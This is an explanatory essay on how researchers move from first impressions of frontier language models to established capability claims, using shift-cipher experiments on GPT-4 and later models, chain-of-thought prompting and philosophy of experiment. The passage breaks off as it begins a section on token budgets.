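# How Open-Ended Probing Establishes What a Frontier AI Model Can Do

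## What does it mean to say that a model can do something?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. People can pose almost any task as text, so the same program may translate a letter, write code or work through a physics problem. Frontier models are the most capable of these programs at a given moment. When a developer releases a new one, nobody has a full list of what it can do. The developer and outside researchers run formal tests, but much of what people learn about a model starts when someone types in an unusual request, sees a result that looks impressive or strange, and tries again with changes. Open-ended probing is this practice of trying varied inputs and tasks, without a fixed test or a settled hypothesis, to find out what a model does. It often leads to a claim of the form "the model can do X". Researchers and regulators routinely rely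 on such claims, usually without saying what would make one true.

### From prompt to answer

A prompt is the text that a user gives a model. Software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) describe the next steps in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* A mathematical function at the core of the model scores every token in a fixed vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. Another procedure turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token, usually by a random draw. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the cycle until the answer is complete. Because of the draw, two runs of the same prompt can give different answers, one right and one wrong.

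The scores depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that developers arrive at by training. The model predicts the next word in passages of existing text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Later rounds of training teach it to follow instructions. No engineer writes a routine for decoding ciphers or translating Polish. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that developers do not know what their systems can do until they test them, "and sometimes not even then". It quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who called predicting a model's capabilities before training "a fun guessing game".

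Every trial tests the core function together with a setup: the version of the model running on the developer's servers, the prompt, the sampling settings, whether the model writes out its reasoning first, the tools it may use, the amount of text it may produce, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. If the model works as an agent, taking actions and reacting to the results, the setup includes a scaffold, the program that feeds it those results and lets it use tools. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls this program a harness. Elicitation is the work testers do after training to bring out a model's best performance, through better prompts, tools, scaffolds, repeated attempts or a little further training. Barnett and Thiergart warn that testers who do this badly will conclude that a system cannot do something it can.

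The line between a model and its setup is partly a matter of choice. Harding and Sharadin count only the core function as the model, and admit that this is largely a convention. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that an ability the bare model lacks may appear once a scaffold is added. A claim about what a model can do should therefore specify whether it refers to the bare model or the model with its scaffold.

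### Performance and capability

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns CAT into FDW. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, to decode a sentence encoded with a shift of 13. It did so perfectly: "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When they encoded the same sentence with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

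GPT-4's performance is what it did on those two runs. Whether it can decode shift ciphers is a question about its capability, the underlying capacity that may or may not show on a given occasion. Linguists and psychologists, following Noam Chomsky, call this competence. A child can have the competence a test is meant to measure and still fail because she misunderstood the wording of the question.

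Performance can fall short of competence, as GPT-4's results on shift ciphers show. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) found that GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts when given a plain prompt. When the prompt told it to work letter by letter, its average rose to 32%. On an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, it was nearly perfect, so it could already do the arithmetic that the cipher requires.

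Performance can also overstate what a model can do. Internet forums hide puzzle answers and spoilers by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, and this shift is over 100 times more common in online text than a shift of 12. A model may have learned that one shift without learning a general method.

Sceptics usually bring up the distinction to discount a model's successes. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that it also applies to failures, since an error need not prove that the competence is absent. They add that anyone who says an obstacle masked a competence needs independent evidence of the obstacle, because otherwise the same excuse could be used to defend any claim of competence. The number version of the cipher task is this kind of evidence.

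### A conditional account

Harding and Sharadin start from a naive test, in which a tester asks a model one question and judges from the answer whether the model has the ability. Luck can make the result misleading. They imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It will eventually produce any given correct answer, but nobody would say it could do much. Bad conditions can also make the result misleading, as can a subtler kind of coincidence. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the model's reply of 57 is correct but is no evidence that it can add.

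They propose that a model can do X "just when it would reliably succeed at doing X if it 'tried'". More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions under which, across a range of suitable questions, the model reliably succeeds at X if its output is best explained as directed at doing X. They put "tried" in quotation marks because they make no claim about will or intention, and they offer a behavioural test for it. An output counts as an attempt at addition if it changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does. The reply of 57 fails this test because it would still be 57 if the user asked for 24 + 34.

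A tester who follows the account puts many questions to the model under several sets of conditions, throws out the answers that were not attempts, and looks at how often the rest succeed. In symbols, the tester is searching for conditions $B$ such that

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}, B) \geq \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the success rate that counts as reliable.

Nearly all the disagreement is about $\delta$ and $B$. Harding and Sharadin set no value for $\delta$. They say that it depends on the capability, and that a single case of producing hate speech, for example, may be cause for concern. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a similar threshold on the chance of success per attempt, to separate stable capability from lucky guesses. Without a threshold, a model could count as able to do something it rarely does. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts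 on average, someone who runs it a hundred times and reports the best run will more likely than not have a success to report.

The account requires only that "there exists some set of background conditions" $B$, so one favourable setup is enough to show that a model can do X. Showing that it can't would require failure in every setup, which is more than anyone can test. Other definitions are stricter. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model has a capability if its average score over a range of prompts exceeds a baseline. A model that succeeds with one wording in twenty has the capability on Harding and Sharadin's account but, unless the baseline is very low, not on this one. It seems reasonable to choose the definition to suit the purpose. Someone worried about misuse should care about the best prompt, because a determined user will look for it, while a hospital buying a transcription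 tool should care about the prompts its staff will write. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by treating the claim that a model can do X in a particular deployment as separate and narrower.

They also raise an objection to their own view. Suppose developers trained a model so thoroughly against hate speech that it never attempted any, whatever the prompt. The conditional "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true of the model, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. The authors reply that the definition could also require the model to have a practically available action, meaning one it has a real probability of taking, that would lead to its doing X. This answers the objection but makes the definition more complicated. The objection is weaker for existing models because, as they note, clever prompts get around this kind of training and a little further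 training undoes it.

### Four levels of claim

Claims about models can be sorted into four levels by how much they assert. A small example can illustrate all four.

| Level | Form of the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | This run did X | The model decoded one secret message |
| Rate | This setup does X this often | It decoded 40 messages out of 50 |
| Capability | The model can do X across setups | It decodes messages in several ciphers and prompt formats |
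| Construct | The model has trait T | It reasons |

To establish an observation, a researcher needs the transcript (the full record of the run), a note of the setup and a check of the answer against the original message. These make it certain that the event happened, but establish very little else. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failure "an observation rather than a diagnosis", because it may come from an accident of sampling, an ambiguous question or software that misread the answer. Single successes deserve the same caution.

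To claim a rate, the researcher has to choose fresh messages before seeing any results, keep the setup and the scoring rule fixed, and count every attempt. Even then, 40 successes out of 50 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89% for the true rate. The estimate also applies only to messages like those fifty, which is a serious limit. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of cipher messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding procedure is the same.

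To establish a capability, the researcher rewords the prompt, changes the worked example, switches to other ciphers and uses improbable messages, and checks whether the model still succeeds each time. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 would have failed at the shift of 12. If a model passes, the researcher still has to state the limits of the claim, because success on several ciphers does not show success on all of them. *Rashid* (2026) describes a harder case, a text in an undisclosed language encrypted with a scrambled alphabet. The model in that test could not undo the cipher even when explicitly told to try, and it consistently guessed English when the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French.

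"Reasons" is a claim about a construct, a trait that nobody can observe directly and that people infer from behaviour. Testing the claim requires rival explanations that predict different patterns of error, because a model could decode any number of messages correctly without reasoning. Prabhakar and colleagues built their experiment around such explanations. They tested GPT-4 on 500 seven-letter strings, from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", at all 25 possible shifts. A model that applied the rule exactly would score 100%. One that applied it step by step with occasional slips would do worse as the number of steps grew. Memorisation would produce a peak in accuracy at 13, the shift most common online, and a habit of favouring likely text would produce better scores on real words.

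The 100% accuracy did not appear, but the other three patterns did. Accuracy fell as the shift grew and then recovered between 20 and 25, as expected if the model sometimes shifted letters the shorter way round the alphabet. There was also a peak at 13. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was partly memorising and partly doing a noisy, probabilistic kind of reasoning, which is a more informative and more modest claim than "it reasons". A follow-up to the 2023 experiments, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), found that o1, a model OpenAI had trained specifically to reason, did substantially better but remained sensitive to the probability of the answer. These results are for models of 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how accurate a current model is. Higher scores also don't settle whether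 a test measures the trait it is named after, a question psychologists call construct validity.

### Benchmarks and open-ended probing

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring rule. *CipherBank* (2025), which is presented as a test of reasoning, asks models to decrypt simulated private data from five domains, encrypted with nine algorithms. Because everyone can run the same questions, people can compare success rates between models and over time. A benchmark can detect a gain of a few percentage points that nobody would notice in conversation.

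A benchmark cannot measure anything its designers left out. Harding and Sharadin list capabilities for which a good benchmark may never exist, such as making new mathematical discoveries, writing beautiful poetry and organising a particular user's calendar. Scores can also be misleading for the abilities a benchmark does cover. Millière and Buckner describe how test questions leak into training data (contamination) and how competition for leaderboard rank produces models that score higher on the test than their underlying ability warrants.

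Someone probing freely can follow up on anything that looks odd, and so discover abilities nobody had thought to list and unusual kinds of failure. For example, reading GPT-4's answer about the apocalypse reveals that the model had replaced the message with fluent English about something else, whereas an accuracy score would only have marked the answer wrong. McCoy and colleagues argue that tests designed around human abilities are especially likely to miss weaknesses of this sort, because people do not have them.

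The weakness of probing is that the prober chooses what to try next and which results to show. A collection of striking transcripts therefore doesn't show how often a model produces such results, and it doesn't allow a fair comparison between two models. If the collection contains nothing about a task, perhaps nobody tried it.

A controlled test, which checks a stated hypothesis by varying one factor and holding the others fixed, avoids much of this, but someone must first have a hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues got theirs from the way developers train language models. They reasoned that a model that learns by predicting likely text should do worse on rare tasks and improbable answers, even where probability shouldn't matter. They then chose eleven tasks to check this, and they had reason to expect the trouble with the shift of 12 before they tested it.

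## How does a first impression of a new model become a finding?

McCoy and colleagues made their predictions before they ran their cipher experiments, but most people who try out a new model start without any and have to decide what to make of a surprising answer. When such a surprise has become an accepted result, researchers have usually done six things: noticed the behaviour, repeated the trial, varied the input, found where the effect stops, described it so that others could produce it, and tested the description on fresh cases. This sequence is a reconstruction from a few well-documented cases, not a standard agreed by any scientific body, and in practice people skip steps, reorder them or leave some to their critics.

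### The steps, on one small task

Suppose someone gives GPT-4 the words "paintings. the with pleased totally not was he True," and asks for them in reverse order. The model answers, "True, he was not totally pleased with the paintings." The example is from McCoy and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 on word reversal and ciphers. Their results show what that person would have found at each further step.

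Running the same prompt again guards against a lucky draw of tokens, but it has limited use. McCoy and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the draw is, to zero. At that setting a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a hundred repeats provide little more evidence than one. Testing new sentences provides more. GPT-4 correctly reversed 97% of ordinary sentences from an online news service.

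All of those sentences were fluent English, so the next step is to try sentences that aren't, keeping everything else the same. McCoy and colleagues swapped some of the words for unlikely ones of equal length, then shuffled the result until no grammar was left ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). Reversing a list of words takes the same steps whatever the words are, but GPT-4's accuracy fell to 53% on the shuffled sentences. The claim "it can reverse a list of words" therefore has to be narrowed to something like "it reverses a list of words reliably when the result is a likely sentence".

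A description that others can use has to include the setup. McCoy and colleagues named the exact version (gpt-4-0613, reached through OpenAI's programming interface), printed their prompts and published their test items and the model's responses. They also noticed informally that GPT-4 did much better at reversal in OpenAI's chat interface. If they had reported only that "GPT-4 is bad at reversing shuffled words", readers who tried the task in the chat interface might have contradicted them.

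The tester needs new cases because a description written to fit one set of sentences will naturally fit that set. The tester has to fix the wording of the claim, collect new material and predict the result before running the test. McCoy and colleagues tested their idea about likely answers on other tasks. When GPT-4 translated Pig Latin into English, its accuracy was 83% for likely sentences and 28% for unlikely ones. When they asked it to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, the figures were 83% and 2%. If a prediction fails, the tester goes back to varying the input, so the steps are often repeated.

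### Exploration in the philosophy of experiment

Scientists worked like this long before there were language models, but philosophers paid little attention because they thought of experiments mainly as tests of theories. In 1997 Friedrich Steinle and Richard Burian independently published studies of what both called exploratory experimentation. Beauchemin and Staley summarise the two accounts in *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation*. Steinle studied nineteenth-century work on electromagnetism, where researchers systematically varied many conditions and looked for stable rules and suitable terms in which to state them. Burian wrote about the biochemist Jean Brachet, who wanted to find out where nucleic acids such as DNA were in the cell and in what order they appeared. Brachet had no settled theory of what these substances did, so he checked each laboratory technique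 against the others to make sure they were detecting the same thing.

Steinle's electrical researchers, Ampère and Faraday, were reacting to the surprising discovery that electricity and magnetism interact. In *Classifying exploratory experimentation*, Mättig (2022) treats surprise as one of three occasions for exploring. Researchers also explore when a general theory is too coarse to predict the details of a particular system, and when new equipment lets them study conditions nobody has examined. The release of a frontier model can involve all three. Knowing in general how developers train language models is not enough to predict which tasks a given model can do, the new model may go beyond what earlier ones did, and eventually something it does surprises people.

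Mättig argues that explorers always have background theory but lack a theory of the thing they are studying. Someone probing a new model knows roughly how its developer trained it and can use that knowledge to choose prompts, but has no theory from which to predict whether the model can draw. Mättig also quotes Steinle's view that single exploratory experiments "carry little weight" and that conclusions come from series or networks of them. A single transcript is likewise weak evidence about a model, and a conclusion needs a series or network of transcripts.

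The philosopher Jutta Schickore has objected that these historical studies describe what explorers did without explaining why it should produce knowledge. The objection is fair and applies equally to a list of six steps. Beauchemin and Staley answer that exploration is a context of inquiry and has no special procedures. A researcher's aims determine which mistakes would be serious, and so what needs checking. Researchers alternate between using their instruments and assumptions and criticising them, and they argue that this criticism entitles researchers to their conclusions. Asking GPT-4 to decode a message with a shift of 2 can therefore be exploration for one person and a test for another. The explorer mainly risks overlooking something interesting, and can tolerate some false alarms. Once the same person publishes a claim, false alarms become the main concern, so the checks have to be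 stricter.

In *Saving the Phenomena* (1988), James Bogen and James Woodward distinguish data, the records an experiment produces, from phenomena, the stable features of the world that scientists infer from those records. Thermometer readings from samples of melting lead are data, and they differ slightly because of impurities and the quirks of the instrument. The phenomenon scientists want to explain is the melting point, which no single reading need match exactly. Transcripts are also data. "GPT-4 reverses likely sentences better than unlikely ones" describes a phenomenon, and it can be true even though GPT-4 reverses some unlikely sentences perfectly.

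Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer, *Inventing Temperature*, suggests how people can test for a trait before they know exactly what it is. He calls the process epistemic iteration, in which each stage relies on an imperfect earlier one and improves on it. People started with the sensations of hot and cold and built instruments that mostly agreed with them. They came to trust the instruments enough to overrule the sensations when, for instance, the same water felt warm to one hand and cool to the other. Better instruments then corrected the earlier ones. Work on ciphers has gone much the same way. Researchers began with a rough concept, "can decode shift ciphers", and a rough test for it. The results led them to distinguish knowing a few common shifts from applying a rule, and Prabhakar and colleagues then designed a better test around that distinction.

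Iteration can also go wrong if a tester keeps revising a test until it agrees with a first impression. The concept and the test will then support each other, though both may be mistaken. Chang's thermometer makers could compare their instruments with other instruments and with regularities such as boiling. A tester needs an equally independent check, such as a different task that should show the same effect.

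### Step-by-step reasoning

The best-known discovery made by prompting is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) uses it as a case study. The technique grew out of in-context learning, the earlier finding that a language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) added intermediate steps to those examples. An ordinary example might say that Ana has three boxes of twelve pencils, gives away five, and is left with 31. A chain-of-thought example also shows the working: three twelves are 36, and 36 minus 5 is 31. After seeing several such examples, models wrote out their own working on new questions and scored higher in mathematics.

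At that point the examples might have accounted for most of the improvement, since they showed the model how to solve this kind of problem. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues removed them in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) and found that adding one sentence, "let's think step by step", was enough to produce the reasoning and the better scores. Holtzman and Tan place this in a tradition of exploratory prompting that goes back to GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model that would summarise a passage if the user typed "TL;DR" after it. The idea in both cases was that certain phrases come before certain kinds of text in the training data. People who write "let's think step by step" tend to follow it with reasoning, so a program that continues text should do the same.

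Kojima's result was also unusually easy to check. Anyone with access to a model could run a set of questions with and without the sentence and compare the scores. The questions, model and scoring rule stayed the same, so the sentence was the obvious explanation for any difference. If the effect had been a quirk of one system, tests on other models could easily have shown that. Holtzman and Tan report that chain-of-thought prompting has since held up across families of sufficiently large models.

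McCoy and colleagues tried both kinds of prompt on shift ciphers. Writing out steps substantially raised accuracy at decoding but appeared to lower it at encoding. The models still did better at a shift of 13 than at neighbouring shifts, and better at 1 and 3 than at 2, so evidently they were not applying the rule exactly even when they wrote out the steps.

Accuracy rises when the model writes out intermediate steps, and the usual explanation is that the model uses those steps to reason. This is plausible, because each new token depends on all the text before it, so a written "36" is available when the model subtracts 5. But Holtzman and Tan mention later work in which models benefited from extra computation without "thinking" out loud, so at least some of the gain might come from the additional processing and not from the content of the steps. Comparing accuracy with and without the steps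 can't separate these explanations, however often people repeat the comparison.

Developers then built the practice into their models. According to *Evaluation of OpenAI o1* (2024), GPT-4 could reason in steps when a user prompted it to, whereas o1 does so before every answer. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to train o1 to solve problems through a chain of thought that users do not see. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model in a similar way. Holtzman and Tan complain that as soon as the technique worked, the field stopped calling it prompting and renamed it "inference-time compute".

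The 2022 scores are therefore out of date, and the claim that adding this sentence improves accuracy is partly out of date too. It was a finding about models that did not reason in steps unless someone asked them to, and o1 does so without being asked. If the gain disappeared on such a model, that would not show that Wei or Kojima had been wrong.

### First impressions of GPT-4

In 2022 the computer scientist Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft got early access to GPT-4. A *New York Times* report carried by the Deccan Herald describes what they tried. They asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and the result was good enough that Bubeck remembered thinking, "What is going on?" They asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. Its answer was to arrange the eggs in three rows on the book and lay the laptop on top as a flat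 platform for the rest. They also asked for a program to estimate a patient's risk of diabetes and a letter in the voice of Gandhi supporting an electron as a candidate for US president.

They continued for several months and in March 2023 published a 155-page paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper presented GPT-4 as an early and still incomplete version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means a machine that can do anything a human mind can do.

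The unicorn became the most famous example. The group asked GPT-4 to draw one by writing code in TikZ, a diagram language, and got a recognisable animal made of simple geometric shapes. A follow-up test provided better evidence. According to Eisenstein, in *A test of artificial intelligence*, the researchers heavily modified the code, erasing the horn, and asked GPT-4 to turn it back into a complete unicorn. Bubeck argues that the model had to find the code that drew the head, work out where a horn belongs and at what angle, and write the missing lines. It did this correctly, which he called "undeniable evidence that reasoning is happening in those systems".

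The horn trial was a good exploratory step. The model could have produced the first drawing by reproducing unicorn code from its training data, but the group's altered version was probably never published, so recall explains the repair much less well. Still, the repair is a single observation. A reader would want to know how often attempts fail, and what happens with a missing leg or tail, with animals that have no standard picture, and with code in which the parts are harder to identify. Bubeck moved from the observation to a construct, reasoning, without first establishing failure rates or results on such variations. The group did report failures, including a Sudoku puzzle that GPT-4 could not solve and several other areas in which it consistently did poorly.

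Outside researchers could not carry out the missing steps on the same system. The group had worked with a version that OpenAI had not yet fine-tuned to avoid hate speech and other unwanted content, and Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Eisenstein that the experiments were "not reproducible", because it was unclear exactly which version the group had tested and how OpenAI had trained it. Other researchers reported that the public GPT-4 was changing. An outsider who asked it for a unicorn and got a poor one would not have known whether the original result was a fluke or the public model was worse at drawing. A good unicorn would have been evidence of what the public model could do, but would have shown little about the early version.

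According to its introduction, the paper took a subjective and informal approach that might not meet the standards of rigorous evaluation. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, who pointed this out to the *New York Times*, considered the paper an example of companies using the research format for publicity. A more charitable reader could accept the caveat and treat the paper as a list of things worth testing, though the title is harder to read that way.

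The AI researcher Gary Marcus made a different objection in an essay that Communications of the ACM republished. He thought the claim about AGI was too vague to assess, and asked whether a calculator might also count as an early and incomplete version of AGI. His main complaint was that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about GPT-4's training data, so nobody could tell whether the model was solving new problems or ones it had already seen. He added that OpenAI had begun to put users' experiments into its training data, so even a newly invented test might not stay new. Even with access to the early version, an outsider could have reproduced every drawing and still not known whether any of the tasks was unfamiliar to the model.

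Marcus is right about the claim that GPT-4 has general intelligence, which depends on how well the model handles material that was not in its training data. But he goes too far when he says that outsiders have to take everything on faith. The training data were secret, but outsiders knew that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 largely to predict text from the internet, and anyone can measure what is common or rare there, which turned out to be enough for a serious test.

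### Common and rare ciphers

McCoy and colleagues titled their September 2023 paper *Embers of Autoregression* in reply to *Sparks*. Autoregression means predicting the next word from the words before it. They argue that a system keeps traces of the problem it developed to solve, much as human backs ache partly because the mammalian body plan evolved for walking on four legs.

Shift ciphers are almost ideal for testing McCoy and colleagues' prediction about rare tasks, because there are 25 of them and all need the same operation. The researchers counted how often each appears in C4, a large public collection of internet text that they used in place of OpenAI's undisclosed training data. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most common. A shift of 1 is the natural textbook example, Julius Caesar used 3, and internet forums use 13. The researchers then tested GPT-4 on 100 ordinary sentences at every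 shift, with prompts that stated the shift and included a worked example.

GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences at a shift of 1, 76% at a shift of 3, and at least 50% at a shift of 13. It decoded 2% at a shift of 2 and under 3% at every other shift. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, decoded 21% at 13 and none at any other shift. A general rule would not explain GPT-4's success at 1 and 3 but failure at 2. The hypothesis did not fully fit the results either, because GPT-4 did better at 1 and 3 than at 13, which is by far the most common shift in C4. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that OpenAI's data may have contained a different mix of documents.

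The researchers tested some of the rival explanations. One was that GPT-4 might be unable to spell because it reads tokens rather than letters, but it spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words correctly. Another was that the rare version of a task might usually be harder in itself. GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse alphabetical order, and alphabetical order appears about 150 times as often in C4. If reversing the order were the difficulty, GPT-4 should show the same gap when sorting numbers. It scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order, which appear about equally often.

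Their other main prediction concerned likely and unlikely answers, and it rests on a short piece of probability theory. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a message $m$ is the right decoding of a cipher text $c$ is

$$P(m \mid c) \propto P(c \mid m)\,P(m).$$

The term $P(c \mid m)$ is how probable the cipher text is if the message is $m$, and $P(m)$ is how common the message is in general. For a known shift, only one message can produce the cipher text, so $P(c \mid m)$ is zero for all the others and how common they are should make no difference. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will give near misses some probability. Suppose it sets $P(c \mid m)$ at 0.9 for the correct message and 0.05 for a near miss that is a hundred times more common. Multiplying by how common each message is gives relative scores of 0.9 and 5, so the wrong message wins. The paper claims only that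 a system facing this problem should behave roughly as if it calculated these terms, not that GPT-4 actually does so.

This reasoning predicts particular mistakes as well as a lower score. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences, replaced one word in each with an implausible one spelled almost the same way, and encoded the sentences by shifting each letter 13 places. One sentence should have decoded to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", but GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". It also turned "we need to collaborate with otters" into "others". Across the whole set, both models produced the plausible word more often than the correct one. This result is much harder to explain away than a low score, because the researchers had written down the wrong answers in advance.

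Even in this planned study, reading the transcripts revealed behavior that the predictions had not covered. At a shift of 10, GPT-4 sometimes replaced the whole message with a famous quotation, such as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. At a shift of 2, it wrote about decryption and code breakers when the message was about a political decision or a city council. These are not likely sentences, so the theory about common answers doesn't account for them. The paper suggests that words from the instructions had leaked into the answer.

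They claimed only that one task is harder for the model than another, never that the model can't do it. Plain prompts were enough for this, because to show that a shift of 2 is harder than a shift of 3, they only had to treat both alike. Bubeck's claim about reasoning can't be defended the same way, since it depends on what the repaired drawing means and not on a comparison.

Holtzman and Tan write that *Embers* showed some of the abilities in *Sparks* to be less general than hoped. None of the eleven tasks in *Embers* involves drawing, repairing code or stacking eggs, so it doesn't refute successes such as the unicorn drawing. It does undermine the inference from an impressive success to a general ability. People make this sort of inference about each other all the time, and a person who can decode a message with a shift of 3 can almost certainly decode one with a shift of 2, but the same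 inference was false for GPT-4.

### The same ciphers on later models

When OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, the same researchers repeated part of the study. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* reports that o1 decoded 47% of messages when the answer was least likely and 92% when it was most likely. On some other tasks, o1 got nearly everything right, so a gap between the common and rare versions might not have shown. The researchers therefore made the tasks harder. When every word to be sorted began with the letter i, so that the first letter no longer helped, o1 again did clearly better in alphabetical than in reverse alphabetical order. When the messages to be decoded were less likely, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

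Token counts can show that one task takes a model more work than another, even when accuracy is near 100% on both. OpenAI hides o1's chain of thought but discloses how many tokens it contains. The model formed words from the first letters of a list of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens on the second-letter version, which is the rarer task.

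*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested models on shift ciphers, mainly to compare ways of writing prompts. With a plain step-by-step prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini decoded 93.6% of words at its lowest reasoning setting and 98.4% at its highest, averaged over all 25 shifts. A model that could decode only three familiar shifts could not score nearly that high. However, every item was a single seven-letter string from the most probable group, so the experiment cannot show whether unlikely answers still cause errors. Another prompt cut o3-mini's score to 24.6% at the highest setting, which *Strategy-Induct* attributes to badly formatted answers.

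Researchers have studied encoding less than decoding. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1 decoding a Caesar cipher but then failing to encode a text with a shift of 3, even though its written steps were correct. McCoy and colleagues had also found encoding harder than decoding for GPT-4, but the DeepSeek-R1 example is a single exchange and only suggests where to look. More complicated ciphers were still a problem in 2025. In *CipherBank*, all the models made many errors on the Vigenère cipher, in which the shift changes from letter to letter.

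These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are well behind the current frontier. The claim that GPT-4 fails at a shift of 2 was true of one version with one style of prompt and went out of date within about a year, but the claim that unlikely answers are harder still held for a model trained in a different way. Claims about what makes a task harder may last longer than claims about scores, although two generations of models are limited evidence.

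### Is exploratory prompting science?

Holtzman and Tan think the many researchers who look down on prompting as fiddling are confusing two activities. Prompt engineering is the search for wording that raises a score on a particular task, without trying to understand why it works. Prompt science uses prompts to discover and confirm regularities in a model's outputs. They divide prompt science into exploratory prompting, which tries new prompts to discover new behaviour, and prompting studies, which vary prompts systematically to confirm a hypothesis. They compare prompt science to behavioural science and see it as a complement to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model through its internal components.

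They argue for exploration partly on historical grounds. In-context learning and chain-of-thought reasoning came from people trying things out, while they think researchers who study a model's internals have mostly confirmed existing hypotheses. They also propose that a successful discovery should be unlikely in advance, because earlier models lacked the ability, and predictable afterwards, because people can then use it reliably.

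Chain-of-thought prompting meets both halves of that standard. The repaired unicorn meets the first, but whether it meets the second is unknown, because nobody published how reliably the early GPT-4 repaired other drawings and outsiders had no way to find out. The standard therefore separates the two cases, which is a point in its favour. Exploratory prompting can produce a lasting result or an anecdote, depending on what people are able to do afterwards.

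Holtzman and Tan are less convincing about how easy the follow-up is. They say that researchers who study models can "go back to the same subject" and change one detail, which psychologists can rarely do. This is true of a model whose parameters anyone can download, and they acknowledge that such models are easier to test. It was not true of the GPT-4 that Bubeck's group used, which could change without the researchers knowing.

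They also underrate theory when they write that discoveries about language models have rarely come from theoretical foresight. *Embers*, which they use as a case study, started with an analysis of how developers train the models. Someone trying things at random might have noticed that GPT-4 fails at a shift of 2, but would have had little reason to compare "owl" with "own". Their history may also be lopsided because impressions that led to nothing don't get named or included in timelines. A list of famous discoveries therefore cannot show how often exploratory prompting misleads people.

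Critics compare the search for a good prompt to p-hacking, the practice of trying many statistical analyses and reporting the one that worked. Holtzman and Tan reply that a model produces answers only in combination with a prompt, so a better result with a better prompt is a real capability of that combination. As an account of what a capability belongs to, this seems right. It does not answer the statistical worry. If someone tries fifty prompts on the same hundred questions, the winner will probably owe part of its score to luck, and only new questions will show how much. (Selection among many attempts also affects how to read a success, which is a subject of its own.)

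Holtzman and Tan's reply to the objection about brittleness is stronger. Small changes in wording can drastically alter a model's answers, and critics conclude that results from prompting are untrustworthy. Holtzman and Tan answer that experimenters want small changes in input to alter behaviour, because this shows what the behaviour depends on. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues treat sensitivity to wording as further evidence that models carry traces of their training.

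The division between exploratory prompting and prompting studies is useful, but it describes parts of a project better than whole papers. Holtzman and Tan call both *Sparks* and *Embers* prompting studies, and a few lines later call *Sparks* exploratory. In *Sparks*, Bubeck's group tested a rival explanation when they removed the horn, and in *Embers*, McCoy's group made unplanned discoveries when they read about code breakers in the answers. Readers need authors to say which results they predicted and which they came across, since an unplanned result still has to pass a test on fresh cases.

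## How much does the experimental setup change what is found?

GPT-4 reversed words better in OpenAI's chat interface, but McCoy and colleagues did not study why. Other researchers have since kept the model and tasks the same, changed part of the setup, and measured the effect. Some changes made almost no difference, while others nearly tripled a model's score.

### Token budget

An agent uses tokens whenever it reads a file, runs a command or writes out its reasoning, so a token limit restricts how much work it can do on a task. Generous limits are expensive, and many testers set modest ones. To find out how much performance these testers miss, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt to six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The researchers, most of them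 at the UK government's AI Security Institute, also reused the institute's results from two cybersecurity tests, bringing the total to twelve models and seven benchmarks.

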